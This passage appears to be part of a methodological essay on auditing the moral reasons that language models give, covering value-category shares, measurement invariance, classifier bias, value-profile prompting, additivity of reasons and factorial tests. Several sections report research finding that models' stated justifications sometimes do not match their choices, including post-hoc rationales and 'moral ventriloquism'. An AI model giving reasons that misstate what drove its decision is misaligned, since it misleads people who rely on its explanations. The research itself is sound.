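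An auditor, unlike a biologist, still has the original counts and can use them instead of shares. Huang and colleagues, for instance, report the percentage of conversations in which each value appeared, and one value's percentage doesn't fall when others appear too. On that measure, promises would score 100% for both groups in the audit of broken promises. The auditor still has to count both sides in the same way. Huang and colleagues found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users, but they looked for implied values only on Claude's side.

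Models can produce longer lists than people. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar compared the criteria that models and philosophers wrote for 100 dilemmas. They chose these dilemmas because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that the models' lists lacked. Even so, 741 of GPT-5.4's criteria had no counterpart in the philosophers' lists, while 167 of the philosophers' criteria had no counterpart in GPT-5.4's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 418 and 256. The task was to write a marking scheme, which encourages long lists, so the difference may be smaller when a model explains a single verdict.

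Russo and colleagues found that autonomy's share was about four times as large in the models' rationales as in people's. A difference in how many values each rationale named probably doesn't explain this gap. For both groups to have mentioned autonomy equally often, people would have had to name about four times as many values per rationale as the models did, which seems unlikely for comments on a forum. With smaller gaps, such as those for the commonsense principles, a modest difference in the number of items ticked per case could matter a good deal, so the average is worth reporting alongside the shares.

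### Which statistic can reveal which difference

These examples still leave out two kinds of difference, one of which is weight. If two constructed judges tick both "promise" and "harm" in every case, but one thinks harm matters twice as much, all their statistics will be identical. Weight can affect the totals only indirectly, for example if judges leave out reasons they consider weak.

Two judges can also have equal category shares while differing in modifiers, the features that affect whether a promise counts as a reason. Imagine 100 promises, of which 20 were made under threat and another 20 to strangers. One judge cites inconvenience instead of the promise when it was made under threat, and the other does so when it was made to a stranger. Each cites promises in 80 cases, so their shares match. Their item-level overlap is 0.60, and an auditor who read the 40 cases on which they differ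 could guess what each judge was responding to. Confirming the guess would require a test that changes one feature of a case at a time.

| Difference between the judges | Category share | Signed share | Item-level overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations noticed | Often, but differences can cancel out and longer lists can create a false gap | Often, with the same two problems | Yes, though longer lists lower it too |
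| Polarity | No, if one category holds reasons on both sides; on a form that records only one side, it looks like a failure to notice | Yes, unless reversals cancel out | Only with signed categories |
| Weight | Only if judges leave out weak reasons | Only if judges leave out weak reasons | Only if judges leave out weak reasons |
| Modifiers | Only if they change the totals | Only if they change the signed totals | Shows which cases differ, but not why; reversals need signed categories |
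| Wording | Can create a gap that looks like a difference in reasons | Can create the same gap | Can lower overlap in the same way |

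## Whether different words for reasons show different values

Suppose a man promises to return a friend's car by noon and brings it back at four without calling. One judge says he broke his word, and another says he was disrespectful. They may be objecting to the same thing. If "broken promise" were the usual label in people's answers and "disrespect" the usual label in models' answers, the share of answers in each category would differ between the two groups even though both labels referred to the same wrong.

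Machidon and colleagues conclude that models have "a narrower and differently weighted moral vocabulary", which could mean different values or only different words. A gap in shares can also come from answer length or from who sorts the answers into categories.

### Using a category in the same way

Before comparing two groups' counts, an auditor needs to know that both groups use the categories in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers who give models tests designed for people usually ignore it. They compare such testing to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

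They use a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is an answer, ξ is the trait behind it, g is a group and F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In an audit, X is the category a judge ticks and ξ is what the judge thinks made the act wrong. A person and a model that object to the same thing should be equally likely to tick "promissory fidelity".

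In a constructed example, people and a model agree that 60 acts out of 100 are wrong because of a broken promise and 40 because of disrespect. Both always tick "respectfulness" for the disrespectful acts. For the broken promises, people tick "promissory fidelity" 90% of the time and the model 60% of the time, and both otherwise tick "respectfulness". People therefore tick "promissory fidelity" for 54% of all the acts and the model for 36%, a gap of 18 points, even though they agree on why each act is wrong.

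Measurement invariance is consistency across groups of judges, whereas the context invariance that holists deny is consistency across cases, and either can hold without the other. Two holists could agree on when a promise counts as a reason and tick "promissory fidelity" in exactly those cases. Two followers of Ross could agree that breaking a promise always counts against an act, yet one might file it under fidelity and the other under respect.

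Some comparisons survive even if measurement invariance fails. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to a test item i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where α is a baseline, λ is how strongly the answer responds to the trait, and ε is noise. A weaker requirement, metric invariance, is that only λ must match. Suppose a model ticks "respectfulness" a little more readily than people do whatever the case, so that its α is higher. Comparing totals would then be misleading. But if λ matches, the auditor can still compare how much each group's ticking rises from one set of cases to another, because the baseline cancels out.

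Models often treat questionnaire items differently from how people do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three models took a standard personality test and tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models gave similar answers to questions about job performance that shared some wording, although people treat those questions as being about different things. These results don't show how models use "respectfulness", but it would be rash to assume that they use it as people do. Neither Machidon and colleagues nor Russo and colleagues tested their categories for measurement invariance.

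### What a judge decides by ticking "promise-keeping"

Moral categories are harder to check than most because ticking one can already involve a moral judgment. Anyone can see that Omar's neighbour used a threat to get a promise from him. But a judge who ticks "promissory fidelity" as a reason why Omar was wrong to stay away must also think that the promise binds him. The threat affects that judgment, but the record contains only a tick or a blank.

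The category can keep a fixed polarity, as McNaughton and Rawling say of fidelity, because judges leave out promises they think don't bind. Two judges' totals for promise-keeping can therefore differ either because one cares more about promises or because they disagree about whether threats cancel them. The disagreement about threats is a real moral disagreement, but the category's label is misleading about what the judges disagree on.

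*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 16 datasets for detecting morals and values in text, gives an example of such a disagreement. You promise your grandfather to take care of his dog, discover that you are allergic, and find the dog a new home. Human coders marked the rule "do your duty" as relevant, but a language model doing the same coding left it blank. The model may have missed the promise, treated the allergy as a release from it, or treated the new home as a way of keeping it, and the blank doesn't show which.

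An auditor can separate the two decisions by asking first whether anyone made a promise, and then whether that promise counts here and in which direction. Nearly all judges should agree on the first, descriptive question. If they do, any remaining difference is about when promises count.

### Sixty values from 3,783 expressions

Russo and colleagues sorted free-text rationales instead of giving judges a list of categories. The final version of their paper, from the 2026 EACL conference, describes the sorting in some detail.

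The software first put the 3,783 expressions into 73 clusters, which overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.09. An expression's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and 0 for an expression on the border between two. Here, 0.09 means roughly that an expression was only 9% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. According to Russo and colleagues' earlier preprint, this was the best score they reached.

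They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, name the clusters, remove redundant ones and move expressions that didn't fit. The five annotators reviewed the result, and four arrived at the same 60 values. This agreement is reassuring about the list of values, but less so about which value each expression was assigned to. The instructions estimated 30 to 45 minutes for the task, which leaves less than a second per expression.

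Sorting errors matter most for expressions that a judge uses often. If the software put a commenter's unusual phrase in the wrong category, the totals would hardly change. But models tend to repeat stock phrases, and putting one of those in the wrong category would miscount every use of it.

The final list also contains near-synonyms, such as care, compassion, nurturing, consideration, thoughtfulness and sensitivity, or welfare and well-being. If people use many of these words for one concern while models use only "care" and "well-being", the models will seem to have narrower values.

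The published shares limit how large this effect can be. Care, compassion and well-being together make up 30.2% of the models' mentions and 10.6% of the people's. If we merge them with nurturing, consideration, thoughtfulness, sensitivity, welfare and child welfare, the people's share rises to at most 23.2%, because none of these six is in their top ten and so each has at most 2.1% of their mentions. The models' share is still at least 30.2%. Merging could therefore shrink the gap from almost 20 points to no less than 7.

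Near-synonyms on the list might explain much of the gap in care, but they can't explain why autonomy came up so much more often in the models' rationales. Even if we merge autonomy with freedom, individualism and self-reliance, the people's share is at most 11.8%, while the models' is at least 22.3%.

### One writer and many writers

Much of the evidence that models have narrower values comes from their ten most common values, which made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Russo and colleagues also used entropy to measure the spread of values within each dilemma, on a scale from 0, when every mention is of the same value, to 1, when mentions are spread evenly. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

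Each dilemma had an average of 32 human judgments, presumably nearly all from different commenters, whereas each model answered the same dilemma 32 times. One person explaining the same opinion 32 times would also repeat a few favourite words. A crowd can have a wider range of values than any of its members, so a fairer test of whether a model's range is unusually narrow would compare one model with one prolific commenter across many dilemmas.

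The rationales may also have differed in length. Russo and colleagues asked the models for a "concise explanation", while the commenters could write as much as they liked, and the paper doesn't report or control for length. Longer rationales have room for side remarks, which reduce the main concern's share of the total. Comparing only the first value in each rationale, or only rationales of equal length, would show how much of the gap is due to length.

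### Whether a classifier works equally well on every text

When a program codes text for values, it may recognise a value in one style of writing and miss it in another. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, using classifiers for the moral foundations, a set of broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They trained small language models on hand-labelled posts from either Twitter or Reddit, then tested them on posts from both sites. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

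A classifier trained on Twitter scored 0.58 for care on Twitter and 0.08 on Reddit. The few Reddit comments it labelled as care were mostly correct, but it missed 96% of those that human coders had labelled as care. Anyone who relied on its totals would have concluded that Reddit users hardly ever talk about care. For fairness, its score fell from 0.64 to 0.10. A classifier trained on Reddit did much better on Twitter, with its care score falling only from 0.56 to 0.42. Most of these drops did not show in the overall scores, because most posts had no moral label and the classifiers still recognised those well.

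Part of the drop may come from the labels. The Reddit coders had separate labels for equality and proportionality, which Naranbat and colleagues merged into "fairness" to match Twitter. Different teams also coded the two sites, so the datasets may have differed in what counted as care as well as in style.

Chen and colleagues found that prompting a larger, general language model worked better across new kinds of text than training a model on labelled examples. But the prompt made a large difference. On the same Reddit comments, the F1 score for authority was 0.21 when the researchers asked about one moral foundation at a time and 0.43 when they asked about all of them together. An auditor could considerably change the share of text coded as authority just by rearranging the questions.

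Russo and colleagues extracted values with Value Kaleidoscope, which was trained on text generated by GPT-4. It may therefore recognise values more reliably in a language model's tidy prose than in a Reddit comment full of sarcasm and abbreviations. Testing this would require coding a sample of both by hand and comparing the error rates.

### Value profiles that changed the verdicts

Russo and colleagues also have evidence that the gap is more than a difference in vocabulary. They estimated how often people cite each value on a given topic, then used these frequencies to sample a different value profile for each answer they wanted from a model. Each profile listed values with importance scores, and they instructed the model that its judgment should be "guided entirely by this profile".

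They measured agreement by taking the difference between the percentage of people who found an act acceptable and the percentage of model answers that did, averaged over the dilemmas. The best method without profiles, pooling the answers of several models, left a difference of 22 percentage points. With profiles, the difference was 8 points, which they report as a 64.3% improvement. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the difference fell from 24 points to 11, or by 54.2%.

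The profiles moved the models' verdicts towards the people's. If models only added value words after reaching a verdict, the profiles should have changed the rationales but not the verdicts. Russo and colleagues point out that this could easily have happened, since the profiles contain nothing about which verdict is right. The change in verdicts is therefore good evidence that value words can affect what a model decides.

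The experiment is weaker evidence that a difference in values caused the original disagreement. The prompt told the models to follow the profile, so the experiment shows how they respond when instructed to apply particular values. It doesn't show which values, if any, influenced their answers without that instruction.

The profiles also made the models' answers more varied, which could have improved the score by itself. On dilemmas that divide people, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. If people split evenly and a model always answers "acceptable", the difference is 50 points. If the model tossed a coin instead, the difference would fall to about zero. The largest improvement was on the most divisive dilemmas, where the difference fell from 31 points to 5.

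Variety can't be the whole explanation. Russo and colleagues also tried profiles made from six broad moral foundations, and these brought no improvement even though they too varied from one answer to the next. The content of the detailed profiles therefore seems to matter, but it is less clear how closely it has to fit the topic. When the researchers made the profiles for all topics resemble people's overall frequencies, the difference was still only 14.2 points, so more than half of the improvement remained. It would be useful to also test profiles of randomly chosen values with the same amount of variety.

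A holist can accept this whole result, because it doesn't require a value to count the same way in every case. A profile might give autonomy a high score without showing whether autonomy counts for or against refusing to pay a brother's tuition. The model has to infer that from the dilemma.

### Reasons before and after a decision

Category shares can also change when the model and the cases stay the same. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. The models reasoned step by step before deciding in one condition, and explained their decision afterwards in the other.

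Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. The researchers called eight of these consequentialist (concerned with outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (concerned with duties and rights, such as treating everyone equally). They scored each model from −1, for only deontological reasons, to +1, for only consequentialist ones, and gave earlier reasons more weight.

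Reversing the order of two instructions raised the average score from 0.052, when the models reasoned before deciding, to 0.230, when they explained afterwards. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning beforehand as favouring deontology, but this is true only by comparison, since 0.052 is slightly on the consequentialist side. If every reason were of one type or the other, the consequentialist share would have risen from about 53% to about 62%. That increase is roughly as large as the 7.3-point gap between people and frontier models on respectfulness in Machidon and colleagues' audit.

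An auditor can't treat the share of a model's reasons that fall into a given category as a fixed trait of the model. If people in an audit explained their verdicts afterwards while models reasoned beforehand, the difference in timing alone could make their shares differ. Russo and colleagues asked their models for the verdict first, so their results describe explanations given after a decision.

The models' decisions changed along with their wording. When the two groups differed in size, the models saved the larger one 79.2% of the time if they reasoned first and 64.1% of the time if they decided first. The order of the instructions may have changed which considerations affected the decision, even though the models and their training stayed the same.

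However, the models saved the larger group more often in the condition where their reasons were less consequentialist. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on associations from their training and then construct a justification in terms of outcomes. The way the reasons were sorted into the two theories may also contribute. The argument "Everyone's life counts equally, so save the five" combines an appeal to equality, which counts as deontological, with a consequentialist reason. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 16 reasons would fit either theory.

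Some of the moral reasoning that models write may be a shared style. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development to score more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Nearly all were at stages five and six, the two highest, whatever the size of the model, whereas most people are at stage four. The responses also hardly varied across dilemmas, and in some models the justification didn't match the choice. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners. Classic dilemmas may exaggerate the effect, since training data contains so many discussions of them.

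### Two judges who care about harm

Even if people and models used "harm" in the same way and meant what they said, citing it equally often would not show what they think anyone should do. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on evaluations of moral reasoning, that people who care about harm can still prescribe opposite actions. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, both care about harm and would both mention it. The utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone and may accept harming one person to spare five, while the Kantian refuses to use the one merely as a means, whatever the total.

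The same is true of fairness. Suppose two colleagues share a bonus, and one did most of the work while the other has a sick child to support. Three judges might each give "because it's fair" as their reason, though one recommends an equal split, another a larger share for the colleague who did more work, and the third a larger share for the colleague with the sick child. A classifier that merges equality and proportionality, as Naranbat and colleagues' did, would count this as agreement.

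Kierans and colleagues distinguish two problems for evaluators. The moral value problem is whether a model's judgments match those of some population. The moral norm problem is whether the model can derive a judgment from the principles of a moral theory and the relevant features of the case. A model can do either without the other. It might predict the popular verdict on the bonus without being able to justify it, or give a flawless Kantian argument for a verdict that most people reject. They think researchers often measure how much weight a model gives something and then draw conclusions about its ability to apply principles.

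Their argument is strongest for broad categories. "Promissory fidelity" narrows the possible prescriptions much more than "care" does, and so does a form that links each category to an act the judge has called wrong. This may partly explain why Russo and colleagues' detailed profiles improved agreement when the six foundations didn't.

### Telling wording from values

An auditor can measure a difference in wording by asking people and models to sort the same written rationales. Any difference in the sorting then comes from how they use the categories. In the constructed example with 60 broken promises, people would file 90% of objections to a broken promise under "promissory fidelity" and the model would file 60%. Dividing the shares by these rates gives 54 / 0.9 = 60 and 36 / 0.6 = 60. The corrected shares are equal, so the difference in wording explains the whole gap. With ten overlapping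 categories, the auditor has to solve a set of equations instead, and small errors in the sorting rates can become large errors in the result.

For free text, an auditor could have someone rewrite people's rationales in a model's style and at its usual length, without changing the reasons, then run the same classifier on both versions. If the shares change, the classifier is responding to style. Readers would have to confirm that the rewriting had kept the reasons the same. Russo and colleagues ran a similar check on their rewritten dilemmas, and readers of the new versions gave the usual answers to questions about the story 86 to 92% of the time.

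An auditor who asks a model whether "he broke his word" and "he was disrespectful" express the same objection should also ask whether they express different objections, because a model that tends to agree may say yes to both. The auditor should also make the purpose of the test hard to guess. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models can often identify from a question's wording which trait it is meant to measure, and may adjust their answers accordingly.

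Verdicts on cases where one objection weakens and the other doesn't are better evidence. Suppose the man with the borrowed car calls at noon, apologises warmly, explains that he is enjoying the drive, and returns at four. He has still broken his promise, but much more courteously. If the model judges him about as harshly as people do in both versions, they probably used different words for the same objection. If the phone call softens the model's verdict much more than people's, the model was judging something different when it talked of disrespect.

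## Why counting mentions does not measure weight

Suppose a model judges 100 small favours and mentions rudeness in 60 of them and danger to somebody's life in four. Each favour scores +2 for the good it does, rudeness adds −1 and danger adds −20, and the model calls a favour wrong if its total is below zero. Rudeness makes up 94% of the objections, although it never makes a favour wrong. Danger makes up only 6%, but any favour that involves it is judged wrong. An auditor who ranked the model's values by these counts would put politeness far above human life. This mistake is especially likely with everyday scenarios, because few everyday acts endanger anyone.

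On the form that Machidon and colleagues used, every tick counted the same, so the form did not record how much weight a reason had. They say that models "redistribute attention" across categories, which fairly describes a change in counts. They also write of "moral priorities", which suggests an order of importance that the ticks don't show.

### From counts to importance

"Matters much" can mean that a consideration had a large total influence over a set of cases, or that it weighs heavily when it is present. If a consideration r always contributes the same amount w_r, and the judge mentions it n_r times, its total contribution is n_r × w_r. In the example, this is 60 × (−1) = −60 for rudeness and 4 × (−20) = −80 for danger. Ranking by counts alone would put rudeness first, which is wrong even for total influence. Counts would give the right order if all the weights were roughly equal,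 but whether they are is usually what the auditor wanted to find out.

Dividing a reason's mentions by the number of cases where it was present improves on a raw count. If judges leave out weak reasons, they will mention heavy ones in a larger fraction of the cases where those are present. If 90 favours were rude and the model mentioned rudeness in 60 of them, rudeness has a rate of 67%, while danger, mentioned in all four cases where it was present, has a rate of 100%. But the rate can't exceed 100%, so if a model always mentioned both theft and danger to life, the two would have the same rate, however much more weight it gave one of them.

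Counting mentions also assumes that each consideration contributes a fixed amount and that these amounts add up. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes this additive model, on which someone ought to do something if and only if the reasons for it have a greater total weight than the reasons against it. The model requires reasons to be separable, meaning that what each one contributes doesn't depend on which others are present.

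### Contrast arguments

In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan criticised a common type of argument that relies on adding. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) illustrates this type with James Rachels's argument about euthanasia, which compares two cases. In one case, a man sets out to drown his cousin and does so. In the other, a man sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by. The cases differ only in that one man kills his cousin and the other lets his cousin die, and neither seems worse. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either.

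Kagan calls this a contrast argument. It varies one factor, holds everything else constant, and draws a general conclusion from the result. If the factors' contributions simply add up, one good pair of cases is enough, because whatever the cases share cancels out and leaves the contribution of the factor that varied. If they don't add up, the pair shows only what the factor does against that background. Someone could hold, for instance, that killing is worse than letting die unless the agent acts from malice, which is already so bad that the distinction adds nothing. The distinction would then make no difference between the two murderous men in Rachels's cases, but it could still make one between two kind doctors. That view may be false, but Rachels's cases can't show that it is.

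Brown also gives an example that goes back to Kant. It is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Adding a fixed value for happiness to a fixed value for virtue cannot give both results.

Brown nevertheless thinks that philosophers exaggerate what additivity rules out. We can restore the sum in Kant's example by giving a value to more complicated parts of the situation, such as being virtuous *if* happy, which is true of everyone except the happy villain. Brown therefore suggests calling Kagan's target the "Naive Additive Fallacy". But an auditor's list contains categories like harm and honesty, not combinations like "virtuous if happy". Almost any pattern of judgments will add up if the categories may describe combinations, so Brown's defence of additivity doesn't help an auditor who has to use ordinary categories.

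Another additivist reply is to look for deeper reasons. Keeling quotes Roger Crisp's hope of finding properties for which the additive assumption is safe. An auditor could share that hope but would have to find those properties and then get judges to report them.

### Interaction and reversal

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Let x be 1 if someone broke a promise and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if somebody got hurt and 0 if not. The act's score is

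a·x + b·y + c·x·y

and the factors interact whenever c isn't zero. With a = −2, b = −3 and c = −4, the broken promise lowers the score by 2 when nobody gets hurt and by 6 when somebody does, perhaps because the injured person was relying on it. It counts against the act both times. If c were +4 instead, breaking the promise would lower the score by 2 when nobody gets hurt and *raise* it by 2 when somebody does, which is a reversal of polarity. Every reversal is therefore an interaction, but most interactions needn't be reversals.

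Atomists deny only that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another. Ross let the weight of a duty vary, and on Berker's reading he thought that no general rule determines how. If Ross was right, an auditor who counts every broken promise against the act gets the polarity right, but promises have no single weight for the auditor to find.

Reasons with fixed weights that add up can easily be mistaken for reasons that interact. For example, two objections of −2 each will together defeat a benefit of +3, though neither would alone. Each objection has the same weight whether or not the other is present.

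Other cases are hard to classify. Keeling discusses Horty's example, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but a hot, rainy afternoon is less off-putting than a hot, dry one. Perhaps rain becomes a reason to run when it is hot, or it still counts against running but makes the heat easier to bear, which in Dancy's terms would make it an attenuator as well as a reason.

### Interactions in fifteen million decisions

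Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested how well fixed weights predict people's moral choices. They used 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians in the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from more than two hundred countries decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Their baseline model gave each of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, a fixed value. It applied fixed penalties if a group was crossing illegally or if the car would have to swerve to save it. The higher a group's total, the higher the predicted chance that people would save it.

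This sum, with its fixed weights, correctly predicted 75.6% of the decisions that the researchers had held back for testing. A neural network that could combine the same facts in any way did only slightly better, at 76.8%. The researchers then looked for the dilemmas where the two disagreed most and added terms to the sum to cover them, including some for combinations of two or three features. The expanded model matched the network.

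But that small gap conceals some large errors. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), by the same researchers, covers 12,478,340 decisions and describes a dilemma in which a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The sum predicted that 41.1% of people would save the woman, but 77.9% did. In the sum, the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. To fix this, the researchers added a term for dilemmas between humans and animals. This is much like Brown's way of restoring additivity, since the new term describes a combination.

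Pooling different people may explain part of this error. If many participants always put humans before animals and the rest weigh up the penalties, no single set of weights will fit everyone, even if nobody's own weights interact.

One of the preregistered experiments that Agrawal and colleagues ran afterwards is harder to explain in this way. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with another adult added to each side. If people added up fixed values and penalties like those in the baseline model, the extra adults would cancel out. The researchers predicted that the extra adults would affect choices only when the child's side was crossing illegally, because people would excuse a child who didn't know better but not an adult. Adding the adults significantly changed how often people saved the child's side in three of the four comparisons of that kind,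 and in one of the eight where the researchers expected no difference. Illegal crossing seems to count less against children on their own than against a group with an adult in it, which is an interaction but doesn't require a reversal.

Participants in these experiments did not have to state their reasons. The researchers inferred the weights from choices between cases that differed in known ways, and counting how often people mentioned jaywalking could not have replaced those choices. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people using each factor's average effect. Even a good estimate of that average would give a single figure for illegal crossing and hide how its effect differs between children and adults.

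### Whether "counts in favour" still means anything

Adding is only one way to get from reasons to a verdict. Berker calls the correct way, whatever it is, the "combinatorial function". It takes the polarity and weight of every reason in a situation and returns which available acts are right and which are wrong. According to Berker, particularists deny that any finite formula, additive or not, could express this function. Such a formula would itself be an exceptionless principle, and they want to leave room for judgment about how reasons combine as well as about what is a reason.

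Berker argues that this denial, combined with holism, leaves particularists unable to say what a reason is. Suppose a particularist says that Leila's promise counts in favour of helping her friend move. This might mean that the promise would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. But if that is true of promises at all, it is true in every case, so promises would always count in favour and holism would be false.

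It might instead mean that the case for helping would be weaker if she hadn't promised. A holist can't accept this as a definition either, because taking away the promise may change how everything else counts. In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that someone is my friend is a reason to do something for them, even though doing it for someone who wasn't my friend might be better still.

The particularist could say that the promise contributes to making the act right. Berker replies that this depends on how reasons combine. Suppose that two reasons have the values r₁ and r₂, and the total case for the act is r₁² + r₂. If r₁ is a reason against the act with a value of −3, it adds 9 to the case for the act. If the two values are multiplied instead, reasons of −3 and −2 make a total of +6. We can speak of contributions only if the function that combines reasons is what Berker calls "quasi-additive",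 meaning that reasons for an act always strengthen the case for it and reasons against always weaken it. Most possible functions aren't quasi-additive, and Berker asks how particularists could know that the actual one is if they also think nobody can state it.

### Lechler's reply

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that we can know what a reason contributes in one case without knowing how reasons combine in every case. Perhaps weights add up in some situations, while in others the reasons against an act count double. Even if no finite rule sorts situations into these two kinds, a reason against the act weakens the case for it in both.

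Berker had described one such patchwork that fails. It takes 500 points off the total whenever the first reason has a value of exactly 10. That reason is supposed to favour the act, but at that value it lowers the total by 490. Lechler points out that only some patchworks have this defect. A particularist who has found that reasons moved the total in the expected direction in every case so far also has some evidence that they generally do.

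A remaining difficulty is that Dancy says a second reason on the same side can make a case weaker. Lechler explains how with a choice between two bars. One has live music, but the musicians are bad, which is a reason not to go. It then turns out that they play folk, which the person choosing doesn't much like, and that is another reason not to go. But bad playing is easier to put up with in folk music, so the bar now seems less unattractive. To illustrate with numbers, the bad playing might count −5 at first but only −2 once the person learns that the music is folk. If the folk music itself counts −1, the total rises from −5 to −3. Lechler calls the −1 a direct contribution and the change from −5 to −2 an indirect one, and argues that only direct contributions have to match a reason's polarity.

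Lechler shows that particularists don't contradict themselves, since reasons could always count in the right direction even if no formula covered every case. Lechler is less successful at explaining what a contribution is. The examples are still sums with a few adjustments, and Lechler admits that Dancy would probably want more variety than they allow.

If Berker is right, a particularist who accepts holism and denies that there is a finite formula is left without individual reasons that an audit could check. Such a particularist could still compare a model's verdicts with people's, but "because she promised" wouldn't identify anything that helped make the act right or wrong. Berker suggests that particularists might do better to stop talking about individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. Berker's argument would not be a problem for an auditor who agrees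 with Ross.

If Lechler is right, even a particularist can record which considerations counted in a given case, on which side, and perhaps which counted most. An auditor can also tally the records and find, for example, that promises counted in 40 cases. But promises may have had a different weight in each case, and if there is no formula for combining weights across cases, the auditor can't add them up into a figure for how much promises matter.

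## Testing a model's reasons by changing the case

An auditor can find out how a promise affects the verdict in a particular case by removing the promise, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how much the verdict changes. This doesn't require a single figure for how much promises matter. Repeating the test in another context shows whether the promise has the same effect there.

### Four versions of a case

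A test needs at least four versions of a case to reveal a change of polarity. In a hypothetical example, an auditor varies whether someone enjoyed an act and whether the act hurt anybody. A hundred people judge each version, and the figures are the percentages who approve.

| | Without pleasure | With pleasure | Effect of pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless act | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Act that hurts someone | 30 | 10 | −20 |

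The average effect of pleasure is zero, so an auditor who reported only the average would conclude that people don't care about pleasure. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, (10 − 30) − (70 − 50) = −40.

Suppose a model approves of the harmless act 60% of the time and of the hurtful one 20% of the time, with or without pleasure. For the model, as for people, pleasure has an average effect of zero and hurting someone lowers approval by an average of 40 points. But the model ignores pleasure, and its approval rate differs from people's by 10 points in every cell. In a second model, pleasure raises approval of the harmless act from 65% to 85% and lowers approval of the hurtful one from 45% to 25%. This model is further from people, by 15 points in every cell, yet pleasure affects its verdicts exactly as it affects theirs. The auditor should therefore compare the effect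 of pleasure on each act as well as the approval rates in each cell.

A holist would say that pleasure is a reason for approval in one row of this table and a reason against it in the other, while an atomist would say that innocent pleasure and pleasure in someone's pain are different reasons. Both expect the same four numbers, so the auditor can run the test without deciding between them. The test does identify a judge who reasons like the hedonistic utilitarian, because pleasure would raise that judge's approval in both rows.

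A reversal is easier to interpret than a change in size. If 95% of people already approve of an act, pleasure can't raise approval by 20 points, however much they value it. But a group's percentages can reverse without anyone's judgment reversing. This could happen if some people always count pleasure in favour, others always count it against, and harmless acts are close calls only for the first group. Asking the same people about all four versions would settle this, though they might notice what the auditor is varying. A model can judge each version in a separate conversation, so it has no earlier version to compare it with.

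Interactions also take more data to estimate than average effects. With 100 people per version, the margin of error in this example is about 17 points for the interaction and 9 for the average effect. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many people, which is probably one reason researchers so often report averages.

### Three changes of context and 22 models

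Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how changes in context affected the choices of 22 models, ranging from Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected the answers in November 2025. They started from 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule for some benefit. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

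Each dilemma had up to three variations. The consequentialist variation stated benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes by the gang. The emotional one described suffering, such as the hostages' terrified screams. The relational one replaced strangers with people close to you, such as making the hostages your family. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. Sauter and Schirmer recorded how much the probability of breaking the rule changed.

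Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about rules in the original dilemmas moved about as far as lenient ones.

Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. The relational change shifted people's responses most, by 12.2 points, followed by the emotional change at 10.5 and the consequentialist one at 8.3. Most models responded most to the consequentialist change, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to the emotional and relational ones. The order of the human results is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 5 to 19 points for the relational change and from 4 to 13 for the consequentialist one. Sauter and Schirmer also told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have dampened their response to consequences.

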